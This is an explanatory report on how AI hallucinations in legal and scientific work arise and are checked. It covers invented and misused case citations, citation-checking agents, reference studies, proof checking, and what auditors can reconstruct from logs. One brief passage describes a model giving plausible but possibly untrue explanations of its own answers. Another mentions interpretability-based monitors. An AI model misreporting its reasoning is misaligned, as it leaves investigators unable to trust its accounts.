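GPT-5.4 graded all the answers. In a trial on 45 answers, its judgment of whether an answer was fully correct matched that of the majority of three attorneys 86.7% of the time, roughly as often as the individual attorneys' judgments did.

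### Legal products, ChatGPT and lawyers

Vals AI's October 2025 study, *VLAIR*, compared three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT on 200 questions. Lawyers answered the same questions and could use any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, and ChatGPT also scored 80%. Because ChatGPT searched the web by default, the equal scores suggest that searching the open web led to answers about as accurate as those from specialized legal databases, not that retrieval made no difference. The legal products scored 6 points higher for the quality of their sources. ChatGPT had better sources only on questions that needed the latest information, possibly because legal products often search only their own databases.

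The accuracy figures leave out questions that a product could not answer. Midpage, for example, had technical failures on three questions and could not find the right documents for another eight. ChatGPT also failed to find the right documents for eight questions. In those cases, its answers tended to include a warning that it had not found the documents and was answering from memory.

All four AI products scored higher overall than the lawyers, at 74% to 78% against 69%. Vals AI notes that the lawyers wrote shorter answers, which may have lost points by omitting parts of the reference answer. The lawyers received fewer scores of zero. Scores were 14 points lower on average on questions covering more than one jurisdiction.

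The choice of participants limits what a firm can conclude from the study. Vendors could withdraw their products before publication, and those that had signed up for legal research in an earlier Vals AI study chose not to take part in this one. The study therefore has no results for Lexis+ AI or Westlaw's tools. Most questions also specified which body of law to search, so the study only partly tested whether a product could work that out. At least one of the participating companies is a Vals AI customer.

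In practice, a person usually edits what the tool writes. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which upper-level law students completed legal tasks with Vincent AI (a legal research tool that uses retrieval), with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work and raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. The reasoning model also improved the depth of the analysis, while Vincent AI did not add hallucinations.

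The study is good evidence that a retrieval tool can help a person work faster without making more things up. It does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because Vincent AI and o1-preview also differ in other ways. Both are 2024 products. Their makers gave the students free access but did not fund the study.

### Questions that assume something false

One of Vals AI's questions named the wrong jurisdiction by mistake. Three of the four AI products identified the error, as did the lawyers. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) used questions with deliberate errors. One asks how the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, requires organizations to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry, although the GDPR has no such requirement.

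Retrieval may not help much when a question assumes a rule that does not exist. A search will find passages about assessments and safeguards, but a law rarely lists what it does not require, so the model has to infer from those passages that there is no such rule.

Das and colleagues built eight RAG systems by pairing two search methods with four language models, then tested the systems on 317 questions about the GDPR and a national civil code written in French. The share of answers containing at least one hallucinated claim ranged from 8.3% to 48.3%, depending on the system and the law. Most of these answers contained only one. With GPT-5, keyword search led to fewer hallucinations than embedding search on both laws. With Llama-3.1-8B, it led to fewer on the GDPR but more on the civil code.

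These rates should be treated with some caution. Das and colleagues also calculated a stricter rate, which counts only claims that contradict the evidence, not those that merely lack support, so it should never be higher than the ordinary rate. But for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the stricter rate was 16.6%, twice the ordinary rate of 8.3%. The two calculations may have compared the answers with different texts.

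Only 13 of the 317 questions had a false premise, but a legal expert also wrote 142 new questions, including 26 about the GDPR with false premises. These are the shares of answers with at least one hallucinated claim:

| System | General research questions | False-premise questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, keyword search | 34.4% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, embedding search | 28.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4, keyword search | 21.9% | 23.1% |
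| GPT-4, embedding search | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5, keyword search | 15.6% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5, embedding search | 15.6% | 23.1% |

Every system did worse on the false-premise questions, but there were only 26 of them, so a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance. The results for the civil code were also less consistent. Das and colleagues did not test the same models without retrieval, so we can't tell from their figures whether retrieval helped.

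### Newer models still invent cases

Liu and colleagues tested whether invented citations disappear as models improve, as many people expected. They used eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. Each model drafted legal documents from the same 92 prompts, and together they produced more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the volume and page given.

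The rate of hallucinated citations was around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models and fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase from a 2024 version of GPT-4o. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation at the 1.23% rate and a 49% chance at the 6.57% rate.

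Part of the explanation may be that newer models cite less well-known cases. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, which had a median of more than 500 citations in other documents. For the GPT-4o models, the median was as low as 105. An obscure case may suit the argument better, but the model is less likely to have learned its details, and a reader is less likely to recognize a mistake. Newer models also put more citations in each document.

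The main description of the experiment does not mention a search tool, so these rates are probably closed-book. They are a reason to give a model access to a case database, since software can look up a citation's volume and page number and check whether the case name matches.

### From invented cases to misused ones

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which Steven Schwartz faced sanctions, the brief cited judicial opinions that did not exist. Courts have since dealt with many similar filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions involving AI-generated falsehoods. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) puts the total at more than 2,000 worldwide. The legal data company Vaquill found 2,184 entries when it checked the database on October 12, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States.

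In Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, US entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October. The database generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. We can't calculate an error rate from these counts because nobody knows how many filings used AI without anyone noticing a problem.

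Most entries don't identify the AI tool. Vaquill counts 587 US entries involving lawyers, of which 117 name the tool and roughly 30 to 40 of those name a product sold to lawyers. For *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, a 2025 California case, Charlotin lists one fabricated and two misrepresented cases in a filing prepared with Lexis+ AI. Access to a database of real cases evidently doesn't prevent every fabrication, at least when a lawyer can edit the output or use other tools.

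The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows that a brief can mislead a court even when every case it cites is real. Steven Howe represented a man appealing a sentence that had been lengthened because of his leadership role in drug trafficking. A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, which drafted the brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

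The brief cited real authorities, but three of its quotations did not appear in them. It also said that the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court overturned an increase because of how the lower court had counted the participants in the crime, an issue irrelevant to Farris's appeal. The brief quoted *Anthony* as saying there was no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, but he had conceded doing so.

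Howe admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked the draft adequately. The court denied him payment for the appeal, replaced him and referred the matter for possible discipline. It said that citing real cases did not excuse him, and that lawyers need to understand the risks even when the tool comes from a trusted provider.

A tool that retrieves real opinions should invent fewer cases, as happened in *Mata*, but misuse more real ones, as happened in *Farris*. The retrieved text supplies a genuine case name and number, but the model can still misread the opinion or make up a plausible quotation. In an analysis of incidents up to December 2025, Social Science Space reported that fabricated citations were still the most common type, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. However, misused cases are probably undercounted because they take longer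 to spot.

### How well software finds bad citations

If a model can misread a case while writing a brief, another model might catch the error by reading the case again. Liu and colleagues built a test from excerpts of real appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots. They inserted errors into half of the excerpts and added the 300 answers about holdings from the earlier study. An agent then had up to 30 steps to check each excerpt, using a free case database called CourtListener and the web. These are the shares of each type of error that the agent found when it ran on GPT-5:

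| Type of error | Example | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | The volume does not exist | More than 80% |
| Wrong name | The page number belongs to another case | More than 80% |
| Wrong page | The passage is on page 514, not 511 | 52.8% |
| False quotation | One or two words differ from the original | 95.2% |
| Misrepresented holding | The court did not decide what the brief claims | 83.2% |

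Across all types, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors as an agent with search and 58.2% without tools. Wrong page numbers were harder to detect than misrepresented holdings, partly because the official page numbers for many cases are available only through Westlaw or LexisNexis. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that misrepresented holdings are the hardest type. Software altered many of the holdings for this test, and a lawyer's slight overstatement of a real case could be much subtler, so misrepresented holdings may be harder to detect in practice.

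The agent also raised many false alarms. Only 41% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained an inserted error. Errors would be rarer in a careful lawyer's brief than in this test, so a larger share of the warnings would be false. A commercial agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, was correct on 76% of the passages it flagged but found only 63% of the errors. A lawyer could reasonably prefer either agent, depending on how much time she has to check the warnings.

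Some false alarms occurred because a real case was missing from CourtListener, the free database. Of the 132 correct citations in the test that could not be found there, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% as errors. GPT-5, which more often looked for the case elsewhere, flagged 25%. The agents also found more than ten real citation mistakes by the original human authors.

### A real and relevant case can still be bad law

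Suppose that a case exists, the quotation is accurate and the opinion says what the brief claims. The argument can still be wrong, because the case may not be valid law for the dispute at hand. Taranukhin and Shwartz call the missing quality *legal warrant* and define it as a relation

*W*(*c*, *a*, *k*),

where *c* is a claim, *a* is the authority cited for it and *k* is the legal context, including the jurisdiction, the court, the date and the stage of the case. The authority warrants the claim if it exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current on that date and has the legal status that the answer gives it.

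Ordinary attribution tests compare only the claim *c* with the source *a*. If only the date or jurisdiction changes, the test gives the same result, even though the claim may no longer be valid.

Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. They have 60, because a federal agency is a party, but the preceding part of the same federal rule sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. An answer that cited the 30-day limit would be wrong, even though its source was real, on the right subject and contained the number. A person who believed it might give up on an appeal that was still possible.

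They wrote 18 short answers to six test questions of this kind and labelled 42 pairs of claims and authorities. Sources that existed and were on topic often did not support the claim. Because they wrote the answers to illustrate particular errors, the exercise shows that graders can apply the labels but does not measure how often real systems fail. Some of the answers refuse to help, which avoids false claims but withholds information that the law supports.

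Overruled law causes a similar problem, as in Lexis+ AI's mistake about the "undue burden" test. A hospital can delete taldorine's old leaflet from its index, but a legal database has to keep old opinions, partly because a later decision may reject one point and leave the rest valid. Lawyers therefore use a *citator*, a service that records how later courts have treated each case. CourtListener does not record whether a precedent is still good law, according to Liu and colleagues, so an agent that relies on it has to find the later decision itself.

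Which decisions bind a court depends on its jurisdiction. A ruling by California's highest court does not bind a New York court on New York law. Embedding search could still rank a clear explanation from California above a less direct but binding decision from New York. A jurisdiction filter can prevent this if the user or the model sets it correctly.

A retrieved passage may also lack any indication of its legal status. A published decision may include a dissent, in which a judge explains why they disagree with the majority. If software splits the decision into passages without labelling the dissent, the model may present the losing view as the law. A tool that checks whether the source supports the answer would accept it, because the words appear in the decision.

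The hardest error to catch is a missing case. Suppose a tool finds three lower-court decisions that support a client's position but misses a recent appellate decision that rejects it. All three citations are real and support the statements attached to them, so checking them one by one cannot reveal the omission. Legal Research Bench could penalize such omissions because attorneys had already identified the authorities each answer needed. A lawyer with a new question has no such list, so she has to search for contrary decisions herself.

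## Which approach works better for scientific questions?

Models invent academic papers much as they invent court cases. Large public databases list most real papers, so retrieval clearly works better than internal signals for references. It helps less with judging a paper's findings, because a real paper can be wrong. In mathematics, a program that checks the claim can be more useful than any document.

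### References from memory

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten small and mid-sized commercial models for papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language technology. The models had no search tool. Software looked up each reference in three databases and scored the best match from 0 to 100, with the title counting for 60% and the authors and year for 20% each. A reference that scored below 80 counted as hallucinated. A looser version of the analysis put the cutoff at 65:

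| Model | Hallucinated, cutoff at 80 | Hallucinated, cutoff at 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

With either cutoff, OpenAI's newer model did better than its older one, while Anthropic's newer model did worse than its predecessor. The looser cutoff is probably more accurate. In a sample of 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, a model with web search judged 71 to be real, so most were real papers with garbled details. With the looser cutoff, OpenAI's improvement shrinks from 34 percentage points to 7, and Anthropic's decline shrinks from 8 points to less than 4.

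The totals also seem to include references from an easier task, in which the models picked five papers from a list in the prompt. At the stricter cutoff, 41.7% of all references counted as hallucinated. When the models had to recall papers, the rate was higher, at 55.0% for "seminal" papers and 74.1% for recent ones, so the total must include other references. GPT-5-mini gave fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini. If a larger share of GPT-5-mini's references came from the lists, the true improvement is smaller than the one shown in the table.

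Naser concludes that models don't produce references unless asked, because none of the 3,030 control answers contained any. But the control prompt told the models not to cite anything, so this result is weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *GhostCite*, covering 13 models and 40 fields of computer science. The share of invalid references ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, with GPT-5 at 50.9%. No model was reliable in every field. DeepSeek's rate was 2.6% in computer vision but 52.5% in the category "other computer science".

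The two studies' rates aren't comparable, partly because their prompts differed. Naser asked for at least eight papers but told the models to cite only those they were confident existed. *GhostCite*, by Xu and colleagues, demanded exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and forbade an empty list, so a model that could recall only six real papers had to invent the rest or return too few. *GhostCite* also matched references by title alone, requiring at least 90% similarity, so a real title with the wrong authors and year would pass there but fail under Naser's scoring.

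Both studies found that models invent recent papers more often than older ones. In *GhostCite*, 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. This is a serious problem for scientists, who often want the latest work.

### What agreement can reveal

Invented references usually change from one answer to the next, as confabulations do. Naser found that 16.5% of titles cited by only one model matched a real paper, compared with 87.4% of those cited by two models and 95.6% of those cited by three or more. Asking one model three times distinguished real titles from invented ones nearly as well. Of the titles it gave once, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice.

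The likely reason is that a real title appears many times in the training text, while an invented one is only one of many plausible combinations of words. Some of the agreement may be artificial, though. Models that choose from the same list will often choose the same papers, and Naser's figures may include those choices.

*GhostCite* supports the basic pattern without that complication. Xu and colleagues repeated each request and calculated

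stability = 1 − (number of different titles / total number of references).

If 100 references contain 60 different titles, the stability is 0.4. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for real references and 0.04 for invented ones.

A researcher who kept only the references that several models agree on would lose many real but little-known papers. Models can also agree on a common mistake. Sixteen of the published papers that Xu and colleagues examined cited the machine learning paper AugMix under the same wrong title, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations to that version. A model trained on those papers could repeat the wrong title consistently.

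Models did badly when asked whether a reference was real. The 13 models judged 100 references, half of them invalid, and were right 38% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The invalid references came from published papers, so they may have been unusually convincing. Looking up the title is cheaper and far more reliable. The software that Xu and colleagues built searches a local copy of a computer science database, then Google Scholar, then the open web. They checked 400 of the references it had marked invalid and found that 392 were.

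A study of 56,381 papers published at eight computer science conferences from 2020 to 2025 found that only 604 contained at least one invalid reference. The share of papers with one averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. People made some of these errors before chatbots existed, so AI is not responsible for all of them. In an accompanying survey, 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

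### How literature systems search, read and cite

Turning on a search option does not guarantee better references. When Xu and colleagues repeated their test with online search and step-by-step reasoning enabled, the average share of invalid references rose from 52.7% to 54.8%, and GPT-5's share rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. They used a third-party interface, so the vendors' own search products may do better. But Rao and colleagues' study of web addresses, described earlier, found much lower rates of invented links in systems with search.

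Dedicated literature systems control each step more closely. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) describes PaperQA2, an agent that the research organization FutureHouse built with separate tools for finding papers, gathering evidence and writing an answer. The agent turns the question into keyword searches, collects papers and splits them into passages. Embedding search selects the passages closest to the question. A language model then summarizes each passage as it relates to the question and scores its relevance, which filters out many passages that share the question's vocabulary but don't help to answer it. The agent can also follow a useful paper's citations to other papers, or search again. It writes an answer from the best summaries and cites the papers they came from.

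PaperQA2 and human experts answered the same multiple-choice questions about details in the main text of recent biology papers, and both could decline to answer. PaperQA2 got 66.0% of all the questions right and the experts 67.7%, which is not a significant difference. Of the questions they chose to answer, PaperQA2 got 85.2% right and the experts 73.8%. PaperQA2's advantage therefore came from declining when it had not found enough evidence, which it did for about 22% of questions.

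OpenScholar, from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and others, searches 45 million open-access papers. It drafts an answer with citations, notes what the draft lacks, searches for that material and revises. Finally, it checks for statements that still need a citation.

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He et al., 2024) compared GPT-4o with and without this process. When GPT-4o worked from memory, it invented 78% to 90% of its citations. OpenScholar's search and revision made its answers 12% more correct. Experts preferred these answers to ones written by other experts 70% of the time, compared with 32% for GPT-4o's unaided answers. These preferences are weaker evidence than the accuracy scores, because a reader may favor an answer that covers more papers without checking them all.

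These results come from 2024 models. Search still makes a large difference for newer models, as the *HalluHard* results on research papers showed, though many of the claims these models made failed even with search.

### Real papers that are wrong

A literature system can cite a paper correctly and still mislead the reader if the journal has retracted it, meaning withdrawn it because of problems such as serious errors or misconduct. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers. All had attracted wide attention, and the journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B identified 29 as retracted (18%), Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 identified 19 (12%).

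When a model did report a retraction, its explanation was usually wrong. Gemma correctly identified a paper on superconductivity as retracted but gave data fabrication as a reason. In its notice, the journal instead said that the paper misdescribed the materials and methods, and mentioned concerns about the electrical measurements.

The prompt may have made the models look worse than they are. It called for an answer "from its title and abstract", and many models replied that the text contained no sign of a retraction. They may have had information about some of the retractions without using it.

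Agreement between models gives little protection here. All three models labelled 125 of the 161 retracted papers as not retracted, so a researcher who trusted a unanimous answer would have accepted more than three-quarters of them. Comparing models can expose an invented title because it varies between them, but the original claims of a famous paper appear in all their training data.

When the models read the full text of papers that had not been retracted, they wrongly claimed a retraction in only 0.11% of their usable answers. But most warnings could still be false in practice, because few papers are retracted. If one paper in 1,000 had been retracted and a model caught 18% of retracted papers, only about one warning in seven would be right.

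Having a model read the paper more closely would not solve the problem. When Thelwall asked the models to look for clear errors in published papers, Gemma reported errors in at least 97% of the papers from each of eight journals. In a spot check of 30 papers, some of the reported errors were not real or were trivial, and only two were plausible major problems.

A system with retrieval can find the journal's retraction notice, but only if it searches for one. An archived copy of the paper may be identical to the version published before the retraction. Like taldorine's old leaflet, it would then support the answer without any sign that it is out of date. A developer could reduce this risk by checking every retrieved paper against a list of retractions before the model reads it.

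Many wrong findings never receive a notice, though another laboratory may have failed to repeat the experiment or a larger study may have found the opposite. PaperQA2's developers tested a version that takes the claims in a paper and searches for other papers that contradict them. It found an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper in a sample of biology papers, and human experts agreed with 70% of them. The experts' instructions, given in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, were to judge only whether the claim and the other evidence conflicted, not which was true. Such a system can warn a scientist that a finding is disputed, but she still has to compare the studies.

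### Tools that test the claim itself

A model can check some scientific claims by calculation instead of relying on what a source says. Suppose a paper reports that 12 of the 80 patients who took taldorine felt dizzy, and gives the rate as 25%. A model can write one line of code to divide 12 by 80 and get 15%. The result doesn't depend on how confident the model was or how many papers repeat the wrong figure. But the calculation can't verify that 12 patients felt dizzy, and a more complicated program may run without errors while using the wrong formula.

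A *proof assistant* does something similar for mathematics. In Lean, the best-known one for AI work, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as computer code. A small, fixed part of the software then checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. Lean rejects a proof with a false step, however confident the model is. This is one of the few checks that reliably catch consistent errors, even when many models share them.

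OpenAI used Lean in October 2026, when its model proved the local smoothing conjecture. The mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991 to describe how waves focus. A wave can become extremely concentrated, but only briefly. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a Lean version the next day. The result holds in every dimension and also settles two other major problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture.

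No document could have supplied this answer, because nobody had proved the result before. A closed-book model could have produced the same proof, but mathematicians would have had to check every line themselves. OpenAI published both versions on October 26. Although Lean had checked the proof, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data", because people still have to understand them.

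Proof checking can also correct errors in the published literature, which a retrieval system would repeat even if it cited its sources accurately. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the company Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, into Lean. In the process, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

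### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean checks the theorem as written in code, which may differ from the theorem people have in mind. For example, a careless translation could define a number that must be both even and odd. Since no such number exists, Lean would accept a proof of any claim about it, and the proof would be valid but useless. Meta claimed in a May 2026 paper to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into formal code, but according to Quanta Magazine the work was "riddled with errors". Experts were satisfied with later translations by Anthropic and Axiom.

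Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined an earlier OpenAI release covering 372 open problems. Four days after the release, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This comparison can be much easier than checking the proof. For one result about the Riemann zeta function, the proof is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function.

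The accompanying paper may also claim more than the theorem that was checked. In December 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have the same smooth structure. Lean accepted one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. But the six papers in the release also state that infinitely many counterexamples exist, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that the Lean proof covers only one. Readers who see "verified in Lean" on a paper need to check which of its theorems were verified.

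Finally, a proof can't establish that its assumptions describe the physical world. OpenAI's model also proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which scientists use to model moving fluids, can "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed at some points. According to Scientific American, the Lean check all but guarantees that the proof is correct, yet infinite speed is impossible in nature. Physicists need measurements to find out where real fluids depart from the equations. Finding a safe dose of taldorine likewise requires trials. Lean could check the statistical theory behind a trial, and code could check its arithmetic, but neither could detect that a nurse had recorded the wrong dose.

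## What can an auditor, court or regulator check?

Suppose a doctor prescribes 40 mg of taldorine a day on the model's advice and the patient is harmed. An investigator has to find out why the model advised 40 mg when the regulator had already lowered the recommended dose to 20 mg. Asking the model helps little, because it can write a plausible explanation whether or not the explanation is true. Her findings will depend mainly on what the software saved at the time.

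### The records each approach leaves

| Record | Who can interpret it | Can someone reproduce it? | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in the index, with versions and dates | A pharmacist or lawyer | Yes, from a saved copy of the index | Whether the right document was available |
| Search query and retrieved passages | A pharmacist or lawyer, with some help from a developer | Usually, with the same index and search software | Whether the model received the right passage |
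| Answer and citations | Anyone who opens the sources | Not always word for word | Whether the sources support the answer |
| Repeated answers | Anyone | Approximately, with the same model and settings | Whether the answer varied |
| Token probabilities and entropy | A statistician | Closely, with the same model | Whether the model was uncertain |
| Probe score and threshold | Someone who has the probe and its test results | Closely, with the same model and probe | Whether the software followed its own rule |

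The first two records exist only if the system uses retrieval. Any system can save the others, although a closed-book model's citations come from memory.

A retrieval log has to include the text of the passages, because a web page may change after the model reads it. If the log contains only the web address of taldorine's leaflet, an investigator who opens the page in June may see a different dose from the one the model read in May.

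A model's answer is harder to reproduce than a search. Even with greedy decoding, a model can give different answers to the same prompt, because small rounding differences on busy servers can change which token is most probable. Vendors also replace and retire their models, but an organization that runs an open-weight model can keep a copy of the weights. Demir trained one open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate the probabilities that the decision model Jev gives on legal questions. Training took about 90 minutes on one workstation GPU, and the resulting model was almost as accurate as Jev (63.8% against 63.9%). A law firm could rerun it years later, but it also inherits Jev's mistakes.

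### Reviewing the taldorine error

With a full retrieval log, the investigator can first check the index as it stood on the day of the answer. If it contained only the old leaflet, the model may have reported its source accurately, and the hospital has to fix how it updates documents. If the index contained the new leaflet but the prompt did not, the search failed to retrieve it, and the developer should look at how the system ranks passages. If the saved answer gives the correct dose of 20 mg, someone made the mistake afterward.

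If the new leaflet was in the prompt and the model still answered 40 mg, it either ignored the leaflet or misread it. The log may not show which, but an experiment can. Suppose the leaflet reads "The maximum daily dose, previously 40 mg, is now 20 mg." The investigator removes any other source that mentions 40 mg, changes "40" to "60" in the leaflet and asks the question again. If the model answers 60 mg, it misread the sentence and took the earlier dose for the current one. If it still answers 40 mg, the figure must come from the model's memory, because it is no longer in the prompt. Abbas and colleagues used the same idea when they altered dates in retrieved passages.

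An auditor who reruns a model to see whether an error recurs should do so many times. Even if the error doesn't recur in 20 runs, it could still be fairly common, because a model that makes it 14% of the time has a 0.86²⁰ ≈ 5% chance of 20 clean runs. Repeated runs also show only what the model tends to do, not what it did on the day in question.

A simpler test, asking the question without any documents, can mislead an auditor, because a model that can answer from memory may still use the documents when it has them. When Demir gave models only the citation of a court case, the strongest ones picked its holding from five options about three-quarters of the time, so they could often answer from memory. But when the passage was present, hiding the case names and citations lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points.

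### What a confidence score can show

Now suppose the hospital used a closed-book model and saved only its internal signals. The log contains the threshold for withholding an answer, an entropy of 0, and ten sampled answers that all give 40 mg. The investigator can establish from this log that the software followed its rule, that the error was probably not a confabulation, and that a stricter threshold would not have stopped it.

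The log does not mention the new leaflet, so she has to find it herself and compare its date with the end of the model's training data. She could then reasonably infer that the model was out of date, but the score does not support that inference. A high score would have been more useful, because an entropy of 1.8 on an answer that the system released anyway would point to a software fault or to a person who overrode the warning.

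Internal signals are much better evidence about a large number of answers. An auditor can collect questions with known answers, sort the model's replies into groups by confidence, and calculate the *expected calibration error*:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|.

*n*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i*, *N* is the total, and the other two terms are the group's accuracy and average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. On a legal test with 5,314 questions, Demir measured an ECE of 0.504 for Qwen3-8B before training and 0.025 after training it to imitate Jev. The trained model was still wrong on 36% of the questions, but its confidence was close to its actual accuracy.

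A good overall calibration score can hide poor calibration on a small group of questions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about doses with 95% confidence and gets 940 right. Its ECE is only 0.01. If ten of the questions concern drugs whose limits changed after training, and the model gets all ten wrong, the ECE for that group is 0.95. An auditor with a list of recent label changes can test these drugs separately. This is one of the few ways an audit of confidence scores could catch the taldorine error before it harms anyone, and it works only because the auditor has current documents.

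An auditor can also check whether an organization chose a sensible model and threshold. In Demir's test, each question gave an excerpt from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings the cited case stood for. In 1,670 of the questions, the right holding was missing and the correct reply was "none":

| Decision model | Accuracy | Picked a holding when none was right | Replied "none" when the right holding was listed |
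|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| pplx-decider | 73.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |

Perplexity's pplx-decider is more accurate, but a lawyer may care more about avoiding wrong citations. Demir scores a system by

cost = *k* × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews,

where *k* is how many unnecessary reviews one wrong citation is worth. From the figures above, Jev gives a wrong citation on about 18.1% of all the questions and causes an unnecessary review on 18.0%. For pplx-decider, the figures are 25.7% and 1.2%. Jev therefore has the lower cost once *k* exceeds about 2.2. Nobody has measured *k* for legal research, and Demir argues that the choice belongs to the lawyer or firm, not the vendor. A firm that writes down its reasons for the choice gives an auditor something definite to examine.

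### Can a model's internals serve as evidence?

A model's internal signals could in principle show whether an answer came from memory, which a citation can't show. In *ReDeEP*, Sun and colleagues (2024) separated the contribution of stored knowledge from that of the retrieved text. They found that hallucinations tended to occur when the parts of the model that supply stored knowledge had too much influence and the attention heads that copy from the retrieved text had too little.

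A reading like this is weak evidence about a single answer. Suppose that 5% of a system's answers come from memory, and that a probe classifies answers of both kinds correctly 90% of the time. The chance that a flagged answer really came from memory is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%.

The probe could still help an investigator decide which of several thousand answers to examine first. It could also show that the model relied more on memory after an update.

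Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into text that a non-specialist can read. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, Anthropic, December 2026) reports that this work is making progress and that Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but that the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. People in a court or hospital may mistake the text for a record of what the model was thinking, when it is another model output that someone has to verify. To challenge the text in a lawsuit, the opposing party would need access to the model and a qualified expert.

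### What medical regulators expect

In the United States, software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device, and is not regulated as one, if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains these criteria. Under the fourth, the maker must intend the software to let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

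A citation helps meet this criterion but is not enough on its own. The FDA recommends that makers identify the sources, for example by giving the date or version of a clinical guideline, and describe in plain language how they developed the software, what data it relies on and how it performed in validation studies. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. In one of the guidance's examples, software ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It explains how the developers selected the studies, identifies the full reports and summarizes the strength of each. These details could help a doctor notice that the software left out an important study, which a list of citations would not reveal.

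The guidance also addresses taldorine's problem fairly directly. Software that recommends how to use a drug should follow the current version of the drug's approved label, display the source prominently and give users a way to get up-to-date information. A product that answers 40 mg and links to the old leaflet fails this test. The maker of a closed-book product could describe its training data and validation studies, but a confidence score would not show where a particular dose came from. Such a product would probably count as a device. The FDA would not necessarily ban it, but the maker would have to follow the rules for devices.

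The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth criterion, even if it cites its sources well, because the professional has too little time to review them. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients is also a device.

These recommendations concern what a doctor can review before deciding. The European Union's AI Act also covers what an investigator can reconstruct afterward. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. Providers and organizations that use the systems must generally keep these logs for at least six months. High-risk systems include many AI medical devices and tools that help judges research and interpret the law, but not a typical law firm's AI research assistant.

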